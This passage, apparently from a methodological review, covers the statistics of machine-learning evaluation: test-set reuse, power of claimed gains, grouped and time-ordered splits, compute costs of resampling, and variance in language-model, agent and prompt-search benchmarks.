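Kaggle, which hosts machine-learning competitions, provides a cleaner test of the effects of reusing a test set. Each competition's test set has two parts, normally divided at random. Participants upload predictions for the whole set and see their score on the public part after each submission. The score on the private part stays hidden until the end and decides the winner. If participants tune to the public part, their public scores will be higher than their private ones. Because both parts come from the same source, a change of population would not explain the gap.

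*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs et al., 2019) compared public and private scores in 120 competitions with at least 1,000 submissions each. In 29 of the 34 competitions scored by accuracy, the average difference between public and private accuracy was within about two percentage points, and the differences scattered evenly around zero. The other five had very small test sets or non-random splits. Public and private scores agreed closely even in the most popular competition, which drew more than 35,000 submissions. The paper suggests 10,000 test examples as a reasonable minimum to protect against tuning to the test set.

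Public and private accuracy agreed less closely among the top 10% of submissions. In two of the four largest competitions they differed by about a point, with public accuracy higher in one and private accuracy higher in the other. Roelofs and colleagues call effects of this size small, and they are small relative to the spread of scores in a whole competition, but they are twice the half-point gain that a methods paper may report. Roelofs and colleagues also chose not to study changes of rank, because submissions with nearly equal scores swap places by chance even when nobody has tuned to the test data. The Kaggle data are therefore reassuring about scores but much less informative about the order of close competitors.

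### The case for keeping a fixed test set

Evidence from CIFAR-10, ImageNet and Kaggle indicates that researchers collectively fit their methods to a fixed test set far less than people feared, at least when the test set is large. The similarity of competing models, which Mania and colleagues measured, is one likely reason.

A fixed test set also lets researchers avoid retraining other people's methods, which is difficult. Gorman and Bedrick lost three of their nine taggers to software errors. They got 97.42% for NLP4J, against a published 97.64%, which shrank its lead over the Stanford tagger from 0.32 points to 0.07. Retraining Flair 20 times required a computing grid. Researchers who re-draw splits have to retrain every competing method on each one, and if they train a competitor badly, the new method looks better than it is. With a fixed test set, they can use the score that each method's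 own developers published, which stays comparable with later scores.

Stored predictions are even more useful than stored scores because they allow paired tests without any training. GLUE's organisers gave Card and colleagues the test predictions of ten strong models, and the organisers of SQuAD 2.0, a question-answering benchmark, gave them the rates at which pairs of models agree. On SQuAD 2.0, the gaps between models and their agreement rates on the validation set had a correlation of 0.99 with those on the test set. A researcher can therefore work out from validation data, before the final test, whether the test set is large enough to detect the gain in question.

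An organiser who keeps the test labels private can be fairly sure that nobody has trained on them. But whoever re-draws the splits needs every label, so a benchmark with hidden labels can't be resampled unless the organiser does all the training.

All of this assumes that a field has agreed on a large test set. Eve and colleagues note that reference benchmarks are not fixed in medical imaging and time-series anomaly detection, and that researchers build their own evaluations. Even a fixed test set may not separate the best algorithms. The top algorithms were statistically indistinguishable in the public challenge on PatchCamelyon, the lymph-node images that Eve and colleagues used in their experiments.

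### Claims on small test sets

In 2020, Card and colleagues examined whether test sets were large enough to support the improvements claimed for the language models that followed BERT. They collected 119 accuracy comparisons on GLUE from 14 papers, including 57 claims of improvement. Most of the papers reported no significance test on the test set. For each reported improvement, Card and colleagues used all the other comparisons to predict the gain and the agreement between the two models, then calculated the statistical power. Only 46% of the comparisons had adequate power, and about 51% would have been significant. SQuAD 2.0, with 8,862 items, was large enough to detect a gain of 0.56 points, well below the average gain of 2.23 on its leaderboard.

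Christodoulou and colleagues did the same for medical imaging. They reviewed 347 papers from MICCAI 2023, the field's main conference. Of these, 126 were on classifying images and 221 were on segmentation, which means outlining structures such as organs or tumours. More than 80% of the papers claimed to beat earlier methods, and more than half gave no measure of uncertainty.

Their main calculation gives the probability that the runner-up is really as good as the winner. It needs the two accuracies, the number of test images n, and the share c of images that both methods get right. The winner alone is then right on n(p_A − c) images and the runner-up alone on n(p_B − c). With no prior preference for either method, the probability is close to

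Φ( −(difference of the two counts) / √(sum of the two counts) )

Christodoulou and colleagues assumed that two competing methods are both right on 67% of images, the median overlap among five networks on 12 imaging tasks. Suppose the methods score 80% and 79% on 500 images, the median test set size. Only the winner is right on 65 images and only the runner-up on 60, and the probability that the lead is false is about 33%. Reducing that probability below 5% with the same one-point lead takes roughly 6,800 images.

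Among the classification papers, 86% had a probability above 5%, and 58% had one above 30%. The shares were lower for segmentation papers, at 53% and 25%, although their median test set had only 62 images. Each segmentation image yields a graded score for how well the outline fits, which carries more information than a right or wrong answer. Even so, detecting a gain of 0.01 in that score requires a test set about ten times as large.

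These percentages come from the 43 classification and 131 segmentation papers that had a separate test set and enough published detail. The calculation leaves out papers that relied on cross-validation alone, so it cannot show whether their claims were made any more carefully. A probability above 5% also doesn't make a claim false. But the formula treats each method as one trained model and ignores how retraining would change the results, so the doubt should be greater for claims about learning algorithms. Reviewers can now run the calculation with *Claims Reloaded*, an online tool from the German Cancer Research Center (DKFZ).

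### Patients, dates and near-duplicates

Random re-splitting assumes that the examples are independent draws from one source. When they are not, repeated splits give a stable estimate of the wrong quantity. *Model validation in machine learning* (Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer, 2026) gives the example of 600 short brain recordings from 30 people. If the model will be used on people it has never seen, the dataset has 30 independent units, not 600.

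A random 80/20 split of those recordings puts the same people in both the training and test sets. If each person contributed 20 recordings, each test recording has on average about 15 others from the same person in the training set. A model can then learn to recognise people and reproduce their diagnoses. In a comparison, this favours the method that memorises better, which may be the worse one for new patients. Baygin and colleagues write that repetition "cannot convert a known-subject experiment into a new-subject experiment". Repeating the split a hundred times narrows the interval, but the estimate of performance on new patients is still biased.

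The remedy is to put all of a person's data on the same side of the split, and likewise both eyes of one patient or all the images from one hospital. Researchers can still re-draw such splits any number of times, but the number of people limits how far the variance can fall. This problem affected one of the five outliers among the Kaggle competitions. Roelofs and colleagues trace the gap between its public and private scores to a test set of about 4,000 brain recordings from only seven people, which the organisers had divided by person.

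Language data are grouped in the same way, by article instead of by patient. The Penn Treebank's standard split assigns whole sections to the training or test set, while Gorman and Bedrick's random splits assigned individual sentences. Randomly assigning whole articles would have kept each article's sentences, and the vocabulary they share, on one side of the split, and shown more clearly whether the Stanford tagger's lead depended on the choice of sections.

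Time order matters when the model will work on data from after its training period. Three of Søgaard and colleagues' datasets had dates, and for these the new sample was the most recent part. Compared with random splits, the error reduction fell by about a quarter for headlines written a year later and for tweets from the next day, and by about a tenth for the last year of news. A random split can train a model on Thursday's tweets and test it on Wednesday's. It is safer to train on everything before a cut-off date and test on what comes after. This can be repeated with several cut-offs, but those tests cover different periods and use different training sizes, so the variance formulas for exchangeable random splits no longer apply.

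Near-duplicates are harder to spot because nothing labels them. Recht and colleagues looked up the closest training images for every CIFAR-10 test image and found about 800 test images, 8% of the set, that showed the same object in the same pose as a training image. Most models get 99 to 100% of these right. For a model with 93% accuracy overall, the accuracy a on the remaining images follows from

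0.93 = 0.92 × a + 0.08 × 1.00

which gives 92.4%, so the duplicates add about 0.6 points to the score. Re-drawing the split does not help. With 10,000 of the 60,000 images held out, the twin of a test image lands in the training part five times out of six. Researchers have to find the twins first, and then either delete one of each pair or keep both on the same side.

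## What extra splits cost in compute and when to stop

Each re-drawn split requires refitting every competing method. Whether that is feasible depends mostly on how the splits are combined with tuning. The table shows the number of training runs for one method, with 20 splits and a search over 200 settings.

| Design | Fits per method | With 200 settings and 20 splits |
|---|---|---|
| One hold-out, settings fixed in advance | 1 | 1 |
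| One hold-out, tuned | T + 1 | 201 |
| K splits, settings fixed in advance | K | 20 |
| K splits, tuned once | T + K | 220 |
| K splits, tuned again on each | K × (T + 1) | 4,020 |
| The same, with five-fold validation inside each search | K × (5T + 1) | 20,020 |

After a 200-trial search, training on 19 more splits with the same settings adds less than 10% to the compute. Repeating the search on all 20 splits takes about 18 times as much as reusing the settings. For 100 splits, Bouthillier and colleagues measured 21 hours when reusing the settings and 1,070 hours when repeating the search.

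Searching for settings once and reusing them on later splits leaks test data, because the search has already used most of the examples that those splits hold out for testing. The chosen settings therefore suit those examples slightly too well. The advantage is probably small, but it should be larger for methods with more settings, which could bias a close comparison in their favor.

Tuning is part of a learning algorithm, so a claim about the algorithm calls for a new search on every split. Smaller searches reduce the compute this takes. In the 2021 experiments, the spread between searches mostly levelled off before 50 trials, and 20 searches of 50 trials take 1,020 fits. For one of their simulations, Eve and colleagues searched a grid of 12 settings, scored each by three-fold cross-validation inside the training part, and refitted the winner, which takes 37 fits per split, or 740 for 20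 splits.

Buturović notes that researchers generally consider cross-validation too compute-intensive, and unnecessary, for large image datasets. It is more practical for small ones: Buturović's own experiments, about 115,000 fits in total, took several weeks on a home-built desktop with one graphics card.

### Splits, seeds or labels for the same money

A researcher with some budget left can re-draw more splits, train with more random seeds on one split, or pay for more labelled test examples. Let V be the variance of the paired difference between two methods on one split, t the test fraction, and r the correlation between the results of two fits on the same test example. The variance then becomes

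- V × [tr + (1 − tr)/K] with K re-drawn splits
- V × [r + (1 − r)/S] with S seeds on one split
- V/M with M times as many test examples

These formulas cover only evaluation noise and ignore the small effect of an example appearing in one split's test set and another's training set. Using the same r for splits and seeds overstates the benefit of extra seeds relative to extra splits, because a new training set changes a model's mistakes more than a new seed alone does.

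Halving the smallest detectable difference requires cutting the variance V to a quarter. With t = 0.2 and r = 0.5, six splits are enough, as is labeling enough examples to make the test set four times as large. Extra seeds can't do it, because half the variance remains however many the researcher trains. Extra splits can't halve the difference a second time, because that requires a variance of V/16 and splits can't reduce it below V/10. If an algorithm makes the same mistakes in every fit, r is 1, so extra seeds don't reduce the variance at all and the first halving takes 16 splits.

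Whether to buy more fits or more labels depends on their prices. Fine-tuning Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, on 1,000 reviews took Eve and colleagues about half a minute per fit. Suppose that graphics cards cost $3 an hour and labels cost 50 cents each. For a dataset of 1,000 examples with 200 held out, 19 more fits of each of two such models cost about a dollar, the price of two labels. For a dataset of 50,000 examples with 10,000 held out, at $10,000 per fit, four more fits of each method cost $80,000, the price of 160,000 labels. Suppose in both cases that exactly one of the two methods is right on 4% of items.

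| Purchase | Small dataset, cheap models ($1) | Smallest detectable difference | Large dataset, expensive models ($80,000) | Smallest detectable difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | one fit each | 4.0 points | one fit each | 0.56 points |
| Seeds | 20 on one split | 2.9 points | 5 on one split | 0.43 points |
| Splits | 20 | 1.5 points | 5 | 0.30 points |
| Labels | 2 more | 3.9 points | 160,000 more | 0.14 points |

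Extra splits are much better value than extra labels on the small dataset, but labels are better value on the large one. An extra split requires two fits and adds at most one test part's worth of new results, so it can be better value than labelling only if two fits cost less than labelling a test part. On the small dataset, two fits cost about 5 cents and labelling a test part costs $100. On the large dataset, two fits cost $20,000 and labelling a test part costs $5,000. The result for the large dataset depends on the price of a label. At $5 each, the same money buys 16,000 labels and gives a smallest detectable difference of 0.35 points, which is worse than with five splits.

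Running a trained model on the extra examples takes little compute. Scoring one fine-tuned Qwen3-0.6B on 600,000 reviews took about half an hour.

The ranking of the options could change for two reasons. First, extra labels don't reduce the variation in true accuracy from one fit to the next. That variation was tiny for Jordan's CIFAR-10 networks but about two points for the larger BERT fine-tuned on MRPC, where a researcher has to run more fits. Second, the table assumes that the standard error is known. The corrected resampled t-test uses a correlation of 0.2 between splits here, rather than the 0.1 the formula implies, so with 20 splits its smallest detectable difference on the small dataset is about 2.0 points instead of 1.5.

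### Reading the redundancy after three splits

The correlation r decides how much further splits are worth, and a researcher can estimate it early. Eve and colleagues' procedure uses repeated random splits:

1. Run three splits, or five for a less noisy reading, and keep each model's loss on each of its test examples.
2. For each pair of splits, find the examples that both tested. With 1,000 examples and test parts of 200, there are about 40.
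3. Compute how strongly the two models' losses on those examples vary together. Average the covariances over all pairs and divide by the average variance, which gives an estimate of r.
4. Multiply by the test fraction. The result is the redundancy.

With a test fraction of 20%, the redundancy cannot exceed 0.2. A value near 0.2 means that different models keep failing on the same examples, and a value near zero means that their mistakes are almost unrelated. Without the term κ, for examples that one split tests and another trains on, the formula for the sample gain becomes

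K / (1 + (K − 1) × redundancy)

In the simulations with 1,000 training examples, ExtraTrees had a redundancy of about 0.18 after three splits, and the neural network with one hidden layer had 0.065. At 20 splits, the formula gives 20/(1 + 19 × 0.18) = 4.5 for the trees and 20/(1 + 19 × 0.065) = 8.9 for the network.

| Splits | ExtraTrees, predicted | ExtraTrees, measured | Neural network, predicted | Neural network, measured |
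|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.9 | 3.0 | 4.0 | 3.3 |
| 20 | 4.5 | 4.3 | 8.9 | 6.8 |
| 200 | 5.4 | 4.9 | 14.4 | 9.9 |

For ExtraTrees, the last 180 splits add almost nothing, and a researcher who gets 0.18 after three fits can reasonably stop between 5 and 20 splits. The network's low value correctly indicates that more splits are worthwhile, but the formula overestimates the benefit because it omits κ, which a researcher cannot estimate from the study data alone. A κ of 0.04 is enough to explain the whole gap between 8.9 and 6.8.

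Eve and colleagues tested the stopping rule in a preregistered simulation of 243 configurations with 50 runs each. They sorted the 12,150 runs into thirds by their redundancy after three splits. Of the runs in the lowest third, 34% belonged to configurations with a sample gain of at least 7 at 20 splits. In the middle and highest thirds it was about 2%, and no run in the highest third came from a configuration with a gain of 8 or more. High redundancy after three splits is therefore a good reason to stop. Low redundancy shows only that more splits may help, since two thirds of the runs in the lowest third came from configurations with a gain below 7. On 36 combinations of network, training size and metric from the lymph-node images, the formula's prediction after five splits was typically 4% above the measured gain, but individual ratios ranged from 0.38 to 1.29.

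The redundancy estimate is least reliable when labels are scarce. With 20 training examples, each test part has five examples, and two test parts often have fewer than two in common. Redundancy could therefore be computed after three splits in only about 60% of runs, and in a third of runs with 10 training examples. Eve and colleagues found that every algorithm gained from going beyond five splits at these sizes, so a researcher with 15 labels can skip the diagnostic and keep splitting.

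The statistic needs a loss for each example, so it can be used with accuracy or squared error but not with AUROC. It also needs overlapping test sets, so it can't be used with a single K-fold run, whose folds don't overlap.

The redundancy describes only one method's score, which is a larger limitation for benchmark comparisons. Two methods could each have low redundancy even if the difference between their scores does not. The natural adaptation is to compute the same correlation on the paired loss differences, but Eve and colleagues did not test it.

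### Racing

Racing stops cross-validation early for a different reason, which is that one candidate is almost certainly worse than another. Maron and Moore introduced it in 1993 under the name Hoeffding races, and it suits a search over many settings:

1. Score every candidate on the same small batch of held-out examples.
2. Put a confidence interval around each candidate's average error.
3. Drop every candidate whose interval lies entirely above the best candidate's interval.
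4. Score the survivors on more examples and repeat.

Five-fold validation of 200 settings takes 1,000 fits. Dropping 150 settings after the first fold reduces that to 400.

The intervals come from Hoeffding's inequality, which holds for any loss between 0 and 1. After n independent examples, the true error lies within √(ln(2/δ)/(2n)) of the observed one with probability at least 1 − δ. With δ = 5% and 200 examples, the interval extends 9.6 points either side, which is narrow enough to drop a candidate with 40% errors when the best has 20%. Separating two candidates half a point apart would take about 295,000 examples, even without correcting for repeated checks of the data. Intervals for paired differences would be narrower. Racing can discard poor settings with little compute, but the close comparisons that matter in benchmark papers will nearly always use the whole evaluation budget.

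As Eve and colleagues point out, racing accumulates leave-one-out errors, each on a fresh example, and treats them as independent. Errors from re-drawn splits are not independent, so a race using the same intervals on them would eliminate candidates too confidently.

### How often researchers cross-validate

Eve and colleagues cite Kolasa and colleagues (2024), who analysed 220 systematic reviews of machine learning in healthcare. These reviews covered 10,963 studies and reported cross-validation for fewer than 14% of them. This is probably an undercount, since a study is counted only if the reviewer recorded its validation method.

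Reviews that looked at validation directly found K-fold cross-validation much more often. *Machine Learning-Based Early Prediction of Sepsis Using Electronic Health Records* counted 23 of 42 articles that used it and 14 that used a single split into training, validation and test data. *Use of machine learning to analyse routinely collected intensive care unit data* found 161 prediction studies that validated their models, of which 71 used K-fold cross-validation and another 71 used a random subset without it. The K-fold count was 19 of 42 in *Passive Sensing for Mental Health Monitoring Using Machine Learning With Wearables* and 16 of 46 in *Applications of Artificial Intelligence for Metastatic Gastrointestinal Cancer*.

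Together, these make up 129 of 291 studies, or 44%. The studies cover four narrow topics and mostly use small datasets, and the counts do not separate studies that cross-validated their final score from those that cross-validated only while tuning. Still, a single split seems to be about as common as cross-validation in a field where data are scarce and many models take little compute to fit.

### What TabArena spends

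Benchmarks of tabular data, the rows and columns of an ordinary spreadsheet, show what happens when organisers take resampling seriously. Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025), in *TabArena*, compared 16 models on 51 datasets that they had picked by hand from 1,053. Their evaluation has an outer and an inner layer:

- The outer layer produces the scores. Each dataset gets three-fold cross-validation, repeated ten times if it has fewer than 2,500 rows and three times otherwise, because chance matters less on larger datasets.
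- The inner layer does the tuning. On each outer training part, a model tries its default settings and 200 random ones, each scored by eight-fold cross-validation with a limit of one hour.

For most models, the eight inner fits are used both for tuning and as an ensemble that predicts the outer test part by averaging.

That makes 201 × 8 = 1,608 fits for each outer split, or 14,472 for a dataset with nine splits and 48,240 for one with thirty. *Test-Time Compute for Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) reports that the full protocol has 816 outer splits per method, from 17 small datasets and 34 larger ones. One fully tuned method therefore needs about 1.3 million fits. Erickson and colleagues trained about 25 million models, which took about 15 years of computing time in total, or about 19 seconds per model. They publish the results and predictions, so the developer of a new method can make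 paired comparisons with the other sixteen without retraining them.

Of the 13 earlier tabular benchmarks that Erickson and colleagues list, five used a single outer split for every dataset and three more did so for some datasets.

TabArena-Lite keeps only the first outer split of each TabArena dataset, which leaves 51 of the 816 evaluations. With the tuning unchanged, a method would need about 82,000 fits instead of 1.3 million. According to *Beyond IID* (2026), the resulting ranking is comparable to the full one on average. That is plausible because the random variation from using one split per dataset largely averages out over 51 datasets. It does not average out when comparing methods on a particular dataset.

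*Beyond IID* introduces BeyondArena, a successor that adds grouped and time-ordered data and has up to 60 outer splits per dataset. The paper also found that this took too much compute, so it offers a smaller version, BeyondArena-Core, to let researchers with little compute take part. The smaller version keeps a subset of each dataset's splits, chosen so that the ranking of methods stays close to the ranking from all the splits. *Beyond Foundation Models* (2026) already reports results on these core splits, with eight inner folds, across 142 datasets. The core splits were chosen using methods that had already been run, so they may rank a new method incorrectly.

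*ScoringBench* (2026) saves compute by limiting the data instead. By default it runs five-fold cross-validation once and caps each repeat at 3,000 rows, 2,400 for training and 600 for testing. The cap introduces training-size bias. The paper acknowledges that this may slightly favour pre-trained models that take the training rows as input over methods such as boosted trees, which would gain more from the excluded rows.

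*Beyond IID* uses the Wilcoxon signed-rank test to measure significance on datasets with more than three outer splits. That test treats the score gaps as independent, so it may report too many significant differences, as Bouckaert's rank test on overlapping scores did. A test that corrects for the overlap would use the same scores and require no further fits.

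## Benchmarks of models that are not retrained

Most language-model benchmarks score finished models, so the researcher cannot resample the training set. Bouthillier and colleagues say that their framework does not apply when somebody else supplies the model, as with a purchased service or a competition entry, because the test data are then the only source of variation. A language model's answers can also vary, because it usually chooses each word at random from a probability distribution and can therefore answer the same question correctly once and wrongly the next time.

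### Bootstrapping the test items

Researchers often put error bars on a language-model score by bootstrapping the test items:

1. Score the model on, say, 500 items.
2. Draw 500 of those results at random with replacement and compute the accuracy.
3. Repeat this 10,000 times.
4. Take the standard deviation of the 10,000 accuracies as the standard error.

Out-of-bootstrap testing gets new predictions by training a new model on every resample, but an item-level bootstrap only reuses existing results. If a model got 450 of 500 items right, each draw is a right answer with probability 0.9, and the average of 500 draws has a standard deviation of √(0.09/500), or 1.3 percentage points, the same as the ordinary formula for the standard error gives. More resamples bring the bootstrap estimate closer to this value but do not reduce the standard error itself, so the bootstrap does not help a test detect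 smaller gaps.

Miller considers the bootstrap unnecessary for an average score over many questions and recommends it only for complicated sampling schemes or statistics. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) illustrates how little the choice of method matters with two language models that were 0.46 points apart on 10,042 items of HellaSwag, a sentence-completion benchmark. McNemar's test gave p = 0.049, an exact version of it gave p = 0.054, and the paired bootstrap interval just included zero.

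A bootstrap is useful when there is no simple formula for a statistic's uncertainty, as with a model's rank. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, bootstrapped a leaderboard of 16 models on 99 programming problems. For all but one model, the 95% interval for its rank covered two to four places.

### More items or more answers

A researcher can gain power by adding items, pairing the two models' results item by item, or having each model answer every item several times. Miller splits the variance of a score into two parts to show what each of these does. Suppose that the model has a certain chance of answering each item correctly. The between-item variance b measures how much that chance differs from item to item. The within-item variance w measures how much the result on one item varies from answer to answer. With m items and K answers to each,

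Var(score) = (b + w/K) / m

More answers shrink only w, while more items shrink both parts. For the difference between two models that answer the same items,

Var(difference) = (b_diff + w_A/K + w_B/K) / m

where b_diff is the variance across items of the gap between the two models' chances. Pairing makes b_diff small when the models find the same items hard. It does nothing about w, because the models draw their answers independently.

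Suppose a benchmark has 500 items and the model's chances of answering them correctly are spread evenly between 0 and 1, as Miller assumes in an illustration. Then b is 1/12 and w is 1/6. If the two models' chances have a correlation of 0.5, b_diff is also 1/12.

| Design | Answers per model | Standard error of one score | Smallest detectable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 items, one answer each | 500 | 2.2 points | 8.1 points |
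| 500 items, five answers each | 2,500 | 1.5 points | 4.9 points |
| 500 items, unlimited answers | unlimited | 1.3 points | 3.6 points |
| 2,500 items, one answer each | 2,500 | 1.0 points | 3.6 points |

For the same number of answers, new items are better than repeats, but new items may be expensive to write and check.

Miller's example sets b_diff to 1/9, but the stated correlation gives 1/12. With b_diff at 1/12 and w at zero, a benchmark needs 727 items to detect a three-point gap, rather than the 969 that led Miller to recommend at least 1,000 for new benchmarks. But with one randomly drawn answer per item, it needs about 3,600.

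When a model answers a multiple-choice item in a single token, the researcher can avoid w by recording the probability that the model gives to the right choice. Miller advises against trying to remove w by lowering the sampling temperature, the setting that controls how random the answers are. This changes the model's behaviour and can turn within-item variance into between-item variance, which repeats cannot reduce. In the example above, b would triple to 1/4 if the true/false model always gave its more likely answer.

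### What repeated runs of current models show

Zhou and colleagues measured both parts for language models that write code. Each of the 16 models attempted each of the 99 problems five times under each of two prompts, and an automatic judge marked the programs. On average, a model got the same result on all five attempts for about 80% of the problems. Repeats therefore add little precision to a score. Even unlimited attempts would narrow the confidence interval by only 14% for the median model and 23% for the most variable one. By their cost formula, repeating becomes worthwhile once a new problem costs more than about 3.5 times as much as an attempt, and five attempts per problem are optimal when it costs roughly 70 to 90 times as much. They recommend measuring b and w in a pilot with two or three runs, then spending the rest of the budget on new problems.

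Wang reached a more favourable conclusion about repeats. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, an unpaired comparison of two models with accuracy near 50% needs a gap of 11 points for significance. Pairing lowers this to 8 points, and also sampling many answers per problem lowers it to between 2 and 4.

The two results are compatible because Zhou and colleagues calculated the gain for one model's score, whereas Wang measured differences between models, where pairing has already removed much of the between-item variance. Suppose two models have the median variances from the programming study and their chances on each problem have a correlation of 0.8. Sampling five answers per problem instead of one would then narrow the interval for a single score by 11% and the interval for the difference by 30%. The gain also depends on temperature, and Zhou and colleagues used a fairly low one,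 0.3. On a code-reasoning benchmark, Wang found that between-item variance dominated at a temperature of 0.2 and within-item variance at 0.8.

The scores of agents, models that carry out a task over many steps with software tools, vary a good deal from run to run. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) tested three models on SWE-Bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 software repairs. They ran each model ten times with every combination of two temperatures and two scaffolds, the programs that give a model its tools and instructions. Depending on the combination, the best and worst of the ten scores were 2.2 to 6.0 points apart. Scores still varied at temperature zero, where one model solved only 20.4% of the tasks, compared with 31.4% at the other temperature.

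The median standard deviation between runs was 1.5 points. From this, Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that detecting a two-point improvement takes 9 runs of each agent, and a one-point improvement takes 36. These counts account only for random variation between runs on these 500 tasks. A claim about software repair in general must also allow for b_diff. Wang compared two training runs that started from the same model and found that the between-task standard error on this benchmark was about a sixth of the run-to-run standard error. With that ratio, 36 runs detect a gap of 1.4 points on new tasks, instead of 1 point. For less closely related models, the ratio may be nearer one half. The smallest detectable difference is then about 3 points, and more runs would barely reduce it.

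Run-to-run noise matters mostly when comparing models with similar scores. *Accelerate Bench* (2026) reports average scores of 12% to 36% for eight coding agents, with standard deviations of 0.6 to 3.9 points across three rounds. Only agents with similar scores changed places. Some leaderboards now require repeated runs. Terminal-Bench 2.1, a benchmark of command-line tasks, requires at least five public trials per task, according to *DeltaSelect* (2026).

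### Items that come in groups

Repeated answers to the same problem are not independent, because the model tends to get a hard problem wrong every time. Five answers to each of 99 problems are therefore not 495 independent results. Zhou and colleagues found that treating them as independent gives an interval about half as wide as it should be for performance on new problems. The same interval is about twice as wide as it should be for performance on exactly these 99, because the difficulty of the problems is then fixed and only w matters.

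The same happens when several questions concern one passage of text. A model that misreads the passage may get all of them wrong. If groups have g items each and the results within a group have correlation ρ, the variance of the score grows by the design effect,

1 + (g − 1) × ρ

With 500 questions, five on each of 100 passages, and a correlation of 0.5 between questions on the same passage, the design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.5 = 3. The 500 questions then give as much information as 167 independent ones, and at 50% accuracy the standard error is 3.9 percentage points instead of 2.2.

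Miller calculated both kinds of standard error for Anthropic's models on three benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Items | Groups | Standard error, items treated as independent | Standard error, grouped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP (reading) | 9,622 | 588 passages | 0.44 | 1.34 |
| RACE-H (reading) | 3,498 | 1,045 passages | 0.46 | 0.51 |
| MGSM (school mathematics) | 2,500 | 250 problems in ten languages | 0.86 | 1.62 |

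RACE-H has only about three questions per passage, so the grouping matters little there. For a comparison of two models, the grouped standard error takes four steps:

1. On each item, subtract the average gap between the models from the gap on that item.
2. Add up the results within each passage.
3. Square each passage's total and add the squares.
4. Take the square root and divide by the number of items.

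Gaps with the same sign throughout a passage add up before they are squared, which widens the error bar. A bootstrap must likewise draw whole passages, not single questions.

*Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026) reports an experiment whose sample size was planned without accounting for the grouping of pairs by task. The power calculation gave a required number of independent pairs, and the experimenters met it by repeating each of 36 tasks 13 times. The design effects were between 2.4 and 12.4, depending on the model and the outcome, so the 468 pairs gave only as much information as 38 to 195 independent ones.

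What counts as a group is not always obvious. Kotawala tested whether MMLU-Pro, which has 12,032 questions in 14 subjects, is large enough to detect, with 80% power, gaps of the size observed between adjacent models in the top ten. It was too small for four of the nine pairs, and for six when Kotawala treated the subjects as groups. Grouping by subject is right if the 14 subjects stand for a wider range of subjects, but if they are the only ones of interest, four is the better figure.

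### Prompts and scaffolds tuned on a development set

Cross-validation has no benefit when evaluating a finished prompt. As *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) explains, a model that answers deterministically gives the same answer to an item whichever fold the item is in. The average score over equal-sized folds is therefore the score on the whole dataset.

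This changes when part of the system depends on data. Fine-tuning uses a training set, so everything in the earlier sections applies. In experiments by Eve and colleagues, extra splits helped with fine-tuned language models much as they did with image networks. Prompt optimisers, which try many wordings and keep the best, and automatic searches for better scaffolds are also learning algorithms, because they use a development set to produce a prompt or a program.

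A prompt search picks its winner partly by luck. In one *SPLICE* (2026) experiment on grading the sentiment of film reviews, the chosen prompt beat the starting prompt by 5.9 points on the validation items (59.9% to 54.0%) but by only 0.1 points on the test items (56.3% to 56.2%). Small development sets make this worse. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), a search for prompts that check clinical notes found gains of five to seven points on 20 consultations, but these disappeared on 47 others. Chance can also hide a difference. Two prompts in *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026) tied on 24 development examples but were 8.3 points apart on 120 held-out ones.

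The remedy in all three cases was a separate test set. Scaffold researchers often skip this step, and *VERSE* (2026) lists several searches whose results were reported on the same benchmark used for the search. *VERSE* used 110 tasks for the search and 50 for choosing the winner, then measured performance on other tasks, including 107 newer than any in the search. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (2026) divided the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1 into 45 for the search, 10 for choosing and 34 for testing. The tuned scaffold gained 1.2 points with one model, made no difference with another and lost 1.4 points with a third. These results are good evidence against a large gain, but each test task is worth almost three points, so a real gain of two or three points could easily go unnoticed.

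Re-drawing the split helps in different ways depending on whether the researcher repeats the search. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, did not repeat it. They ran prompt searches for eleven models on the mathematics and law questions of MMLU-Pro, kept a shortlist of prompts from each search, and scored the shortlists on a separate pool of questions. One reporting rule took the best prompt on the whole pool and reported its score there. Another chose the best prompt on a random half of the pool, scored it on the other half, and averaged over ten such splits. Scores under the first rule were 0.7 to 0.9 points higher on average for both subjects and both search methods. Most of that gap is probably optimism from choosing and scoring a prompt on the same questions, although choosing on half the questions may also pick a slightly worse prompt.

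Zhang and colleagues recommend a third rule, which averages over the shortlist and gives better prompts more weight. They report that the winner's score exceeds its reference value by 1.0 to 3.1 points. But a prompt that scores ten points higher gets only about 10% more weight, so the reference is close to the shortlist's unweighted average. The excess therefore includes the best prompt's real advantage, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge.

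Re-splitting without a new search can also show how noisy a small dataset is. *SPEAR* (2026) describes dividing 130 labelled rows into halves and re-scoring finished prompts on each. On one labelling task, a single prompt's kappa (a measure of agreement where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect) differed by 0.44 between the halves. The paper attributes the difference to the split, which is plausible with 65 rows in each half. A dozen more random halvings would have tested this explanation without any new model runs.

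To show that an optimiser improves a system, a researcher needs to use K-fold cross-validation and repeat the whole search in every fold, including choosing the winner. The researcher then runs each fold's winner and the untuned system several times on that fold's held-out tasks and compares their results task by task.

With five folds, all 89 Terminal-Bench tasks would be used for testing instead of 34. If the tasks vary equally in both designs, the standard error falls by about 38%, but the five-fold design requires five searches. The searches share most of their tasks, so their results are correlated like the scores of retrained models, and the same cautions about significance tests apply.

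Redrawing the split adds few test items when the test set is most of the benchmark. *HarnessCompass* (2026) describes a scaffold search on 50 random tasks from SWE-Bench Verified, with the other 450 held out for testing. Repeating the search on another random 50 would make the score only slightly more precise, but it would show whether the search finds an equally good scaffold from different tasks. Someone who only wants to know how well the first scaffold works can skip the second search and spend the money on more runs of the 450 tasks, or on new tasks.
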